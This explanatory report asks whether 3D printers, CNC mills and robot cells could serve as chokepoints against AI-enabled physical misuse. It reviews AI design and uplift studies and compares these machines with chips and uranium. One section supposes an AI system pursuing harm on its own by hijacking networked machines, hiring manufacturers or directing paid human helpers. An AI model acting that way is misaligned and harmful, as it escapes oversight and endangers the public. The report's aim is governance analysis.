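# Flexible automated manufacturing as a chokepoint for AI-enabled physical misuse

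## How a digital file becomes a physical object

Flexible automated manufacturing uses machines that can make a different object when given a different file or program, with little manual retooling. Examples include 3D printers, computer-controlled mills and lathes, and many industrial robots. A 3D printer can make a shelf bracket and then a replacement gear, and its operator changes little besides the file and perhaps the spool of plastic.

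These machines are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses but can also contribute to weapons or other serious harm. *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026) lists toys, prosthetic limbs, airplane parts and firearms among the products of 3D printers. As AI systems supply more of the design skill, some people argue for stopping their misuse at the machine that turns a design into an object. They see the machine as a chokepoint, a step that a harmful project cannot easily avoid and that a small number of actors can watch or deny. A chokepoint needs both properties. Nearly every workshop project uses screws, but too many shops sell them for anyone to watch the trade. A rare tool with a single supplier is easy to watch, but watching it helps little if a builder can manage without it.

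Much therefore depends on who handles a file on its way to becoming an object, and on what they can tell from it.

### From design model to mesh

A plain shelf bracket, for example, is an L-shaped piece with two screw holes. Its designer draws it in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which stores the exact dimensions in its own format. At this stage the designer may be the only person who has the file. An employer could review it, as could a software company that stores customers' designs on its servers. Either would see a shape and its measurements and have to guess the purpose.

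For 3D printing, formally called additive manufacturing, the designer then exports the model as a mesh, usually in the STL format. An STL file represents the bracket's surface as flat triangles. For each triangle, it lists the coordinates of the three corners and a "normal", an arrow that marks which side faces outward. The bracket's flat arms need only a few triangles, while each round hole becomes a many-sided polygon. The mesh should also be watertight, meaning that it fully encloses a volume, so that the software can distinguish inside from outside.

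Designers like to share meshes because a mesh gives others the shape without the editable design. *SAMS* (Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting flaws in mesh files, links this habit to the large number of meshes available online. A website that hosts the bracket could examine the file and take it down, but it could not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Slicing, machine commands and firmware

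A printer cannot use a mesh directly, so a program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and works out the path the machine must follow in each one. At a layer height of 0.3 mm, a bracket 30 mm tall becomes 100 layers. *Never Trust the Manufacturer, Never Trust the Client* (Ghazi Asgar, Reddy and Bukkapatnam, 2025) sorts the slicer's settings by who has reason to choose them. The designer picks the density and pattern of the infill, the partly hollow interior that largely determines strength. The machine's owner sets the nozzle temperature and filament diameter, which depend on the machine, and the two must agree on layer height.

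Nearly every print passes through a slicer, which makes it an obvious place for a check. Today's checks concern whether a part will print. According to Roscoe and colleagues, slicers mostly make simple repairs, such as turning a flipped triangle the right way round, and do not assess whether the part is structurally sound or whether someone has tampered with it. Popular slicers such as PrusaSlicer are also open source, so a developer who added a screening step could not stop someone else from distributing a version without it.

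The slicer outputs G-code, a list of movement and process commands that the machine carries out. One line might move the nozzle to a point 10.2 mm along one axis and 14.3 mm along another while plastic flows, and another might set the nozzle temperature to 250 degrees. On many printers, G-code also includes a command to install new software from a memory card. To find out what a G-code file makes, a person would have to reconstruct the object from the movement commands. Software can do this, but it takes more work than looking at a mesh.

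Firmware, the software built into the machine, reads these lines in order and drives the motors and heaters. *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the most common type of plastic printer, in which a heated nozzle melts a plastic filament and lays it down on a platform layer by layer. Simple firmware handles the commands one at a time and never reconstructs the shape of the whole bracket. The manufacturer could add blocking technology, which holds a job until software has checked and cleared the file. Lieb reports that a New York law signed in May 2026 could require printers to have this technology from 2029. Whether such a check would stay in place depends partly on firmware signing, a cryptographic test that lets a machine run only firmware that the holder of a secret key has approved.

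Someone who prints the bracket at home does all of this alone. No one else sees the job before the bracket is finished, unless a company has built a check into the software or the printer.

### When someone else makes the part

Contract manufacturers make parts from customers' files, and many quote prices and take orders online. Ghazi Asgar and colleagues explain that the customer currently sends the STL file and the manufacturer slices it for its own machines. The manufacturer's staff can therefore look at the entire shape before they make anything. They also know who is paying and where the parcel is going, and they can refuse the order.

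Ghazi Asgar and colleagues treat this visibility as a defect, because a dishonest manufacturer could steal the design. They propose that the customer cut the mesh into thin horizontal slabs and send them one at a time, with the manufacturer's computer deleting each slab after printing it. They built the system and ran it on a filament printer. A manufacturer that kept the slabs could still reassemble the shape, and it would still have the finished part on its machine. Even so, customers have good commercial reasons to want such a scheme, and its wide use would make it harder for a contract manufacturer to judge an order in advance.

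### Printers, mills and robot cells

3D printers for plastic are now cheap household goods. Jennings (2026), in *The surprisingly compact Bambu Labs A1 mini drops to $199*, recommends an entry-level model to buyers with little desk space. Such a printer uses thermoplastics, and its layer height, typically a few tenths of a millimetre, limits the vertical detail it can reproduce. The bracket would hold a shelf of paperbacks, but it would soften in heat and be weaker across the layers than along them.

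Metal printers also build parts in layers. Many use a laser to melt thin layers of metal powder. Others shape the part with a binder, and a furnace then sinters it, fusing the metal particles into a solid. These machines can produce internal channels that no cutting tool could reach. They cost far more than a desktop plastic printer and need careful powder handling. They also leave rough surfaces, so workshops often machine the faces where parts must fit together.

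A CNC (computer numerically controlled) machine cuts material away from a solid block. A programmer opens the CAD model in computer-aided manufacturing software and decides which operations will form each feature, in what order, with which cutters and at what speeds. The software then generates toolpaths and writes them out as G-code. The bracket could also be made without a design file, which would leave a check on design files with nothing to examine. Haas' *VF-3SSYT* (2026), a quotation for a mill from the largest machine tool builder in the United States, includes a system for writing G-code for simple routines at the machine's own control panel. Programs can also reach this mill by cable, over a wireless network or from a phone, and only its remote monitoring needs an internet connection.

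A three-axis mill moves its cutter left and right, forward and back, and up and down. It reaches the workpiece from only one side, so an operator has to turn the piece and clamp it again, in a new "setup", to cut the other sides. *MillBill* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that plans machining jobs, used 100 parts from a public library of CAD models, and 90 of them needed more than one setup. In simulation, 66.4% of the parts' surface came within 0.1 mm of the design with a single setup, and 97.4% did with setups from up to six directions. The six-direction figure fell to 89.3% at a tolerance of 0.05 mm, which machinists commonly have to meet.

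A five-axis machine adds two axes of rotation. According to Haas' *CM-1* (2020), a brochure for a small mill, a dual-axis rotary table can hold a part at nearly any angle for cutting, or turn it continuously while the cutter moves. DirectIndustry's catalogue entry *5-axis machining center UMC-750* lists the benefits as fewer setups and better accuracy on complex parts. The UMC-750 weighs almost six and a half tonnes, but a workshop need not buy a dedicated five-axis machine, since Haas sells rotary tables that convert any of its vertical mills. Skills also carry over between machines. Haas (2026) tells schools that its $10,000 desktop mill has the same control interface as a $250,000 five-axis machine.

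Haas designed the desktop mill as a teaching tool that cuts only plastics and machinable wax. A broad middle range lies between it and the most expensive machines. This range includes the compact five-axis mill in Haas' *UMC-500* (2023), a quotation for a school in Tennessee, and the larger one in Revelation Machinery's second-hand listing, *Haas UMC-750 5-Axis VMC, 2022*.

| Machine | Price | Materials | Source |
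|---|---|---|---|
| Small plastic printer | $199 on sale, November 2026 | Thermoplastics | Jennings |
| Desktop mill | From $10,995 | Plastics and machinable wax | Haas |
| Three-axis mill with about a metre of travel | $114,995, or $141,565 with options, April 2026 | Metals and plastics | Haas |
| Compact five-axis mill | $133,895, or $169,374 with options, June 2023 | Metals and plastics | Haas |
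| Larger five-axis mill, built in 2022 | $145,000 used | Metals and plastics | Revelation Machinery |

An industrial robot cell has one or more programmable arms, fitted with grippers or tools, inside a guarded area. Robot arms are less stiff than machine tools, so factories mostly use them to weld, paint, assemble parts or load other machines. The three-axis mill in the table can be part of such a cell. For $2,595, Haas adds a door that the mill's program can open. The door opens this way only if a robot sends a signal that the area is safe or a light curtain guards the opening. Switching a cell to a new product takes a new program and often a new gripper. Besides the arm, a buyer pays for guarding, tooling and an engineer to integrate the cell.

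### The work that people still do

Software is taking over process planning faster than any other part of the job. *MillBill* notes that this planning still relies on human experts, yet its own system went from CAD model to G-code in about 16 minutes per part, using a mid-sized open language model that runs on local computers. Most of this performance came from conventional geometric software, which put 97.0% of the surface within tolerance without any language model. These results come from simulation. The system does not model how to clamp the part or account for tools that bend, vibrate or wear out, and the paper warns that a program that passes in simulation may miss its tolerances on a real machine.

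Clamping takes a lot of a machinist's attention. A fixture has to hold the block firmly without crushing it or getting in the cutter's way, and each time the operator turns the block, they must locate it again to within a fraction of a millimetre. The school's quotation from Haas includes $11,090 for workholding. One of the more expensive options on the three-axis mill is a $6,795 probing system, which does much of the measuring, but someone still has to load and secure the metal.

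More work follows when the machine stops. A plastic bracket may need sanding and paint. A steel one may need heat treatment, which means hardening it in a furnace and then correcting the slight distortion from the heat. Someone also has to measure the part, with calipers in the simplest case. Roscoe and colleagues point out that if the part fails, the workshop has lost the material and machine time and must make it again. Few useful products consist of a single part, so most also need assembly.

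People also do most of the coordination between these steps. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, imagines a near-future composite case in which a contract manufacturer receives an order for a medical device housing through its website. One AI agent proposes a design and flags two features that would be hard to mould, others choose materials and negotiate over machine time, and a human engineer approves the geometry. A 2025 survey that Zhang cites found evidence of deployment for only 9.1% of the industrial agent systems it covered, though that figure may already be out of date.

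### Flexible against dedicated production

Most mass-produced brackets are stamped from sheet steel rather than printed or milled, using a hardened die shaped for that one bracket. This kind of manufacturing, called dedicated production, makes a single part very cheaply but cannot make anything else without new tooling. According to the trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering, refitting a dedicated machining line takes significant time and money, whereas CNC machines switch between parts easily but cannot match the line's volumes.

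Suppose, for illustration, that a stamping die costs $50,000 and each stamped bracket then costs 10 cents, while a flexible cell needs no die but spends $5 on each bracket. The total costs are equal at about 10,200 brackets, and stamping is cheaper above that. For an order of 100, stamped brackets would cost about $500 each, while brackets from the flexible cell would still cost $5 each.

In practice, a dedicated production line pays off only while it is busy. Koren (2006), in *General RMS Characteristics Comparison with Dedicated and Flexible Systems*, cites a maker of car components whose dedicated lines ran at an average of 53% of capacity. He concludes that a dedicated line is the most economical choice if it always runs at 75% of capacity or more and the product does not change, and that flexible machines are better for small quantities. He places reconfigurable systems between the two.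 Engineers design these around a family of similar parts, such as the cylinder heads for several engines.

Koren also explains why flexibility is expensive. The builder of a general-purpose CNC machine does not know what its buyer will make, so it includes every function a buyer might need, and much of that capacity goes unused. The machine also usually cuts with one tool at a time, whereas a dedicated line can use many at once.

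These costs matter a great deal to a car maker but hardly at all to a person who wants five copies of something. For anyone planning harm with a handful of parts, flexible machines would be by far the cheapest route, even at a unit cost that would bankrupt a mass manufacturer. An organisation that wanted hundreds of thousands of the same part would have good reason to build a dedicated line, which restrictions on flexible machines might not cover.

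## The argument that AI makes manufacturing the limiting step

A flexible machine can turn out a handful of harmful parts cheaply, but only for someone with a working design and enough skill to run the job. The case for controlling these machines starts from the idea that AI now supplies the design and much of the skill. Physical misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI help to make or seize physical means of harm, would then depend mainly on access to equipment. The argument has five premises:

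1. AI supplies the design knowledge and skill that a harmful project needs.
2. Making the object is then the step that limits the project.
3. Flexible machines are what would remove that limit.
4. A small number of actors can watch or deny access to these machines.
5. Controls on the machines would prevent enough harm to justify their costs.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. Whether the last two are true depends on the control, since screening files and licensing exports involve different companies and costs. The first three concern the harmful project itself, and invented numbers help show how they fit together.

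Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a project with three independent steps: getting a workable design, obtaining the object, and finishing and using it. The chances of success are 10%, 50% and 40%, so 20 people succeed. If AI help raises the chance of getting a workable design to 90%, 180 succeed. If a government then restricts the manufacturing machines and cuts the chance of obtaining the object from 50% to 10%, 36 succeed.

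| Situation | Successes before the restriction | Successes after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 20 | 4 |
| AI help | 180 | 36 |
| AI help, but buying or theft still works 40% of the time | 180 | 144 |
| AI help, but only 4% can finish and use the object | 18 | About 4 |

The restriction prevents 144 successes when people have AI help and 16 when they do not, so better AI would strengthen the case for it. It prevents 36 if buying or stealing the object works almost as well as making it, and about 14 if nearly everyone would have failed at the finishing work anyway. The actual probabilities differ between projects, and the evidence for them is uneven.

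### Designing a part

AI systems can produce printable files from written descriptions quite reliably. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested language models on 97 mechanical design problems and let them refine their answers over several rounds. The four best models each produced a valid mesh for all but one problem. A slicer will accept a valid mesh even if the shape is wrong.

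*RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models get the shape right, using products from factory automation. The models received a text description, an engineering drawing, a photograph or a rendered image, and had to write a program that builds the part in FreeCAD, a free CAD package. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a valid CAD model most often, in 93% of the single-part tasks. The researchers then compared each shape with a reference shape by dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover together. A perfect match scores 1, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.38. On a stricter version that compares only surfaces, it averaged 0.14. Common failures included omitted fine details and misplaced components in assemblies. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that runs perfectly but leaves the mounting holes out of a bracket.

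These scores probably understate what a persistent user could get. A photograph does not reveal every dimension, and most of the models could not run their code and correct it. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But an approximate shape is of little use to someone who needs one part to fit another, and a novice may not notice the error until the part is finished.

Uplift is the extra success people have at a task with AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. It is also smaller when a good design already exists. A person who downloads a tested file, as people already do with printed firearms, gets little uplift from a model that could have produced it. Uplift is larger when someone is designing a new device or adapting an old design to different materials and tools.

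Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, used an AI agent to design a gorilla-shaped robot and train its movements. The researchers then built the robot themselves and ran the learned movements on it. This matches the chokepoint argument's prediction that design moves to AI while people still do the making.

### Programming the machine

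AI systems have improved quickly at writing machine programs. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early comparison in which GPT-4 wrote better toolpaths than its predecessor but could handle only simple operations such as drilling. By November 2026, the tests in *MillBill* included general-purpose agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent received CAD files of the part and the block of material, a list of cutting tools and a budget of $2 per part, and had to write its own code for the geometry. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's programs left 94.3% of the surface within 0.1 mm of the design, and Opus 5.5's left 83.0%.

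An average of 94.3% can still include spoiled parts, because a machinist can remove leftover metal with another pass but cannot put back metal that was cut away by mistake. The agents mostly went wrong when they converted coordinates from one setup to the next or allowed for the size of the tool, and some added a finishing pass that cut into the part.

The results for a smaller model are more relevant to who could withhold this skill. Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that *MillBill* runs locally, scored 7.9% as a general-purpose agent, below the 10.6% that an uncut block would have scored. The same model scored 97.4% when the system's conventional software did the geometry. Most of the skill for this step therefore comes from ordinary programs, and the *MillBill* team has published its code.

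A path that works for a printer may require a robot arm to reach somewhere it cannot. *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) reports that earlier systems for turning plain-language ideas into printer-ready G-code did not check whether the robot could carry out the plan. The paper presents an agent that uses tools that model the arm's movements, and demonstrates it in a robot cell.

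### An AI agent running a bench

Most such systems are experimental. In a survey cited in Zhang's *Agent Manufacturing*, 75% of industrial agent systems were at technology readiness levels 4 to 6 on a nine-level scale, which range roughly from laboratory validation to demonstration in a realistic setting.

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, late 2026) describes a system at this stage, an agent at the University of Georgia that designed, built and tested a circuit board. A researcher asked in plain words for a notch filter, a circuit that removes a narrow band of frequencies from a signal. The agent decided that the filter should remove the 60 Hz hum of the electricity grid, set numerical targets and drew the circuit. It then wrote programs for a robot arm, a desktop printer that lays down conductive ink and solder paste, and a machine that places components. It scanned the bench with a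 3D scanner on the arm, built a simulation from the scan and rehearsed the whole job in it. The rehearsal exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board.

The researcher then typed one sentence of approval. The agent completed all 42 steps in 2 hours 39 minutes without human help. When the printer did not recognise a tool, the agent had the arm remove and reseat it. The finished board reduced the hum by 50.6 decibels, against a target of 40, and passed five of its six checks. It failed the other because it weakened very low frequencies by 1.29 decibels, above the limit of 0.6. The agent traced the fault, drew a corrected board and rehearsed it.

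Zhou and colleagues had their agent operate the printer through the on-screen controls of its own application, much as a person would, without changing any machine's hardware or firmware. This is direct evidence that an AI system can take over the operator's job on equipment designed for people.

The conditions for this run were favourable, though. The blank boards and electronic components were already in place, and the design needed only eight components and no drilled holes. A person stood at the emergency stop throughout, as the laboratory's safety rules required. Printing ink puts almost no force on a board, whereas a milling cutter can tear a badly clamped steel block loose. One successful run is therefore good evidence about light, standardised work, but much weaker evidence about making a one-off metal part. Heating and cooling also took 93 minutes, which the agent could not shorten,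 while the arm was busy for only 33.

### Trials of AI help with physical work

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much the company's Claude models help people with unfamiliar hardware. Eight employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned them to two teams of four and gave one team access to Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

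Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, discarded the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. The sample was very small, at two teams, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to do alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the other team. Opus 4.7 failed to bring back the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball but could not control the pushes well enough,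 which people using a hand controller had learned to do with some practice.

Both parts of this result have parallels in a workshop. Setting up a printer or robot cell means connecting it to a computer and learning which commands it accepts, and AI has made that much easier. The failure with the ball resembles a machinist's trouble with a block that will not sit flat or a cutter that starts to chatter, where each correction depends on what the last one did. But neither experiment involved making anything, so the comparison is only an analogy.

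A much larger trial tested AI help with skilled handwork in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on tasks that together model making a virus. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that companies use to catch dangerous requests.

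Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group tended to get further before they failed.

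AI helps far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices who had only the internet. The difference between the two trials supports an important objection to the chokepoint argument, that hands-on skill may limit a project more than access to machines does. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach physical technique better than text does.

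The objection is weaker for some kinds of fabrication than for others. A filament printer does the fine handwork, so a novice does not need a steady hand. Clamping metal, treating it in a furnace and fitting parts together require more of the practical judgement that the laboratory novices lacked. Experts also sometimes overestimate how hard such skill is to acquire. The researchers had expected people to struggle to grow cells without a teacher, but 55.3% of the internet-only group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded.

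The participants in the laboratory trial also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or set anything up. The equivalent in fabrication would be a novice who already has a stocked workshop. A control on equipment would act earlier, when people are trying to get access. The trial provides evidence only about how often people fail once they have access, not about how many would fail to get it. The AI models in the trial are more than a year old, and the second Fetch experiment shows how much can change in less time.

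### Materials, assembly and ready-made goods

A project can also stall because it needs something that a flexible machine cannot make. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined which parts would run out first if demand for robots surged. They found that cameras, bearings and batteries were plentiful, but precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, were scarce. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, so current world output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if all reducers were used for humanoids.

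A harmful device could depend on one component or material that only a few firms supply. A government that knew what it was could monitor those firms instead of general-purpose machines. This works less well when a builder can redesign the device to do without that component or material, and AI help with design may make such substitutions easier.

People can often buy the object instead of making it. Project Fetch, for example, used a commercial robot dog. Denain and Rivière put the price of entry-level robot dogs at about $1,600, and estimate that factories made some 16 million drones in 2025. Making an object is attractive mainly when the law restricts the finished product or when no one sells it. Someone could also steal a restricted object, but would risk alerting the owner and the police.

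Controlling manufacturing machines helps most when the finished object is already hard to buy or steal. If the object is easy to buy on a black market, restricting printers would inconvenience hobbyists and do little to stop people who intend harm.

### A lone person with a printer

For someone working alone at home, a 3D printer is cheap and does much of the skilled work. AI can help adapt a design, choose settings and diagnose a failed print. The remaining difficulties are the plastic's weakness, the finishing work and any parts the person has to buy.

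This is the clearest case of a flexible machine removing a limit, since few private people could pay for a mould or a stamping die to make a single object. Suppliers also have the most trouble telling customers apart here, because ordinary hobbyists buy the same printer. A control would have to involve checking the file before the machine runs it, or restricting the other parts the finished object needs.

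### A group or state that retools factories

A state that wants many weapons has other options. It may already own dedicated production lines, and it can order car factories to switch to making weapons. Denain and Rivière report that manufacturers can refit an American car assembly plant in 6 to 10 months. In one of their historical examples, the annual output of American fighter aircraft had been growing by a factor of 1.25 before the demand shock of the Second World War and grew by a factor of 2.8 after it.

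The war in Ukraine led to less centralised production. Makers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, began in artisan workshops rather than ordinary factories, and output grew past two million a year. A ban on sales of advanced machine tools might have done little to stop those workshops, because much of the work of building a small drone is assembling bought components. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to limit drone production eventually.

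Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes a far larger change in production. It argues that AI will automate thinking first and that physical industry will follow more slowly. AI systems would begin by directing human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then learn to do all the work, including building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology, the number of robots could double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. The final stage would be manufacturing with extremely small machines.

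Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar figure by another method. He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. To these he applied John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests its output. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, because most of the extra factories they could build would have no workers. Binder finds that if machines could do all the work, an economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

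Binder expects growth to start slowly, with the economy's total output taking several years to double, partly because the machine tools needed to build robots are in short supply. This gives some support to the idea that the supply of flexible machines could limit production at scale. If so, restricting machine tools would matter most at the beginning, before an automated industry could make its own.

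Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong thought a superintelligent AI would move far faster than the paper describes, while others thought the paper underestimated the obstacles. One argued that energy sets a floor on the doubling time, because a solar panel takes time to generate the energy needed to make another. A second reader replied that nothing in physics requires that time to be long, and gave the example of duckweed, a plant that doubles within days. Another objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar, and cited Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the parts that stay slow.

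Binder answers similar objections. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in his model, so even much more expensive minerals would slow growth only a little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. These replies are persuasive about the long run, but particular parts, such as the reducers Epoch AI's researchers identified, could still run short along the way.

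All of this depends on AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. With such systems, the military stakes would be high, because if economies doubled every year, a state two years ahead of its rival would have four times the output. He also doubts that any government could hold the process back for long, because production would move to places that allowed it. In a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage.

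A state also controls the machines on its own territory. Other governments can only block sales of more machines to it through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to a foreign place or person. Checks on the files people send to desktop printers would be irrelevant to a state.

### An AI system with hired or hijacked machines

An AI system pursuing harm on its own would have no hands, so physical work would limit it from the start. It could pay a contract manufacturer, which raises the question of how a seller should identify an AI agent as a buyer. It could also break into networked machines, much as AI-run cyberattacks break into other computers. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought an AI would do better to commandeer an old factory and repurpose some drones than to instruct human workers.

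The University of Georgia experiment makes part of this plausible, since an agent ran several unmodified machines in sequence. But the agent had a robot arm, a prepared bench and components already in place. An intruder in the control system of an ordinary mill could start a program, but would still need someone to load the metal, clamp it and unload the finished part. A highly automated cell would remove more of those obstacles than a workshop of separate machines.

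An AI might find paid helpers more easily than a suitable manufacturing cell. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human labour before replacing it, and a person who follows instructions can buy parts and assemble them by hand. Flexible machines would then be one of several ways for the AI to act. The relevant controls are checks on customers, security for networked machines and staff who ask what an unusual order is for.

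### Controlling the AI model instead

An AI company can refuse a request before anyone buys material or books time on a machine. One change to its service reaches all its users, but a rule on new printers doesn't cover machines already in use. Governments can also restrict models directly. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily placed Claude Fable 5 under export control within days of its release. For help that only the strongest proprietary models can give, such controls should apply earlier and cost less than controls on machines.

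AI models have trouble detecting harmful requests that look innocent. A model given a drawing of one bracket can't identify its purpose any better than a contract manufacturer can, and the manufacturer at least has a delivery address. A user can also divide a project among several models.

Refusals by AI companies also do not affect software that people run themselves. The *MillBill* system ran an open model on four data-centre processors. Even if every AI company refused to write milling programs, the system's conventional software would work almost as well without the model. Someone who prints a published design may never send a request that an AI company could refuse.

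## How manufacturing machines compare with assets already controlled

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating AI through its hardware because data and algorithms spread freely once published, whereas a chip that one person is using is unavailable to everyone else. A milling machine likewise can't be copied the way a design file or program can. The paper names four properties that make computing power governable. These properties can also be used to test the fourth premise of the chokepoint argument, that a small number of actors can watch or deny access to flexible machines.

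### Six properties

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find an asset or notice its use. The hardware for training a leading AI model is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip cluster, which would draw more than 25 megawatts. An owner could still put one underground or inside another industrial site, and an outsider who found it would not know from that alone what the computers were doing.

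Excludability is the ability to keep a particular person from using the asset. For example, a cloud company that rents out chips can cut off a customer at any moment. Quantifiability means a regulator can measure the asset in units that reflect what it can do, such as the number of chips and the operations each performs per second.

Supply-chain concentration means that few companies or countries make the asset, or make something that every producer needs. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues reported that one company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor could not develop its own quickly. Sastry and colleagues rated computing power high on all four properties, and did not rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any.

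Two more properties matter when comparing manufacturing machines with assets already controlled. One is how specific the asset is to harm, because a control on a general-purpose tool mostly affects people who use it for ordinary purposes. The other is how hard the asset is to replace, because denying someone a machine achieves little if another tool will do the job.

In the table below, a "high" rating always favours control. The first four ratings for AI chips come from Sastry and colleagues, and the others are judgements.

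| Asset | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Specific to harm | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Medium | High | High | High | High | High |
| Advanced AI chips | High | High | High | High | Low | High |
| Consumer printers | Low | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Metal printers | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Five-axis CNC machines | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
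| Industrial robots | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Contract manufacturing | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Enriched uranium is close to an ideal target for controls. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons material is enriched to about 90%. Inspectors can therefore distinguish most civilian material from weapons material by measuring its enrichment level. Few countries run enrichment plants, and the main alternative, plutonium, is subject to similar controls. The controls are weaker at detecting hidden plants. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and Western governments made its existence public in 2009.

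AI chips are far less specific to harm, since the same chip can train a translation system or a dangerous model. Controls on them can still work because training a leading model requires so many chips in one place. If a control on a million chips failed for 1% of them, the 10,000 uncontrolled chips would make up half of the cluster described above, and someone would have to gather them in a building that draws more than 12 megawatts. The same failure rate for a control on five million printers would leave 50,000 uncontrolled, each able to complete a small project by itself.

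Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the controls, partly to protect privacy. The nearest equivalent in manufacturing would be to exempt household 3D printers.

### Consumer printers

China exported 5.03 million 3D printers in 2025, up from about 535,000 in 2017, according to customs data in *Asia AM Watch*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com. Most were desktop machines that print plastic. About 1.95 million went to the United States and just under a million to Germany. *Chinese 3D Printer Exports Surge 90% in First Half of 2026* (Stevenson, 2026) reports another 3.6 million exported in the first half of 2026.

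No one keeps a register of the printers in use, but sales give a rough idea of how many there are. Rules on new sales do not apply to these machines. Cheng reports in *Creality's Hong Kong listing bid lays bare its retreat* that the Chinese manufacturer Creality shipped 4.4 million printers from 2020 to 2024, or 27.9% of the market, which implies a total of nearly 16 million. Adding China's exports since then brings the figure to about 24 million by mid-2026, though owners will have thrown some of those away. The head of a trade association told Lieb that he estimated just over 3 million printers worldwide, which is less than a single year's exports. If industry representatives can be so wrong, a regulator would struggle to establish how many printers there are, let alone who has them.

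Even a better count of printers would not measure the danger, because knowing how many printers are in a house barely helps predict what the owner will make. By contrast, the number of chips in a cluster limits the size of the model it can train in a given time.

Production is much more promising for a regulator. Market research firm CONTEXT's *Quarterly Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Rebound Amid Continued Record-Breaking Entry-Level Growth* (2026) reports that Chinese companies shipped over 90% of printers under $2,500 in 2025. CONTEXT's later *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026) finds that four of these companies (Bambu Lab, Creality, Elegoo and Anycubic) shipped 88% in the first quarter of 2026. About four-fifths of China's printer exports come from one province, Guangdong.

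A government could therefore change what most new printers do by dealing with a handful of manufacturers, which is how New York's law on blocking technology would have to work. But this concentration does not make it easier for those manufacturers to decide whom to supply. Creality's printers sold for about $350 on average in 2025, and the company earned nearly half its revenue from direct online sales. At that price, a serious check on each buyer could cost more than the profit on the sale.

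The concentration may not last, either. Bambu Lab launched its X1 printer in 2022 and had overtaken Creality by 2024. Cheng names two more Chinese companies, Anker and Dreame, now entering the market. If a rule made the leading brands less attractive, other manufacturers could supply the customers who left without needing decades of research first.

### Self-built printers, second-hand machines and manual tools

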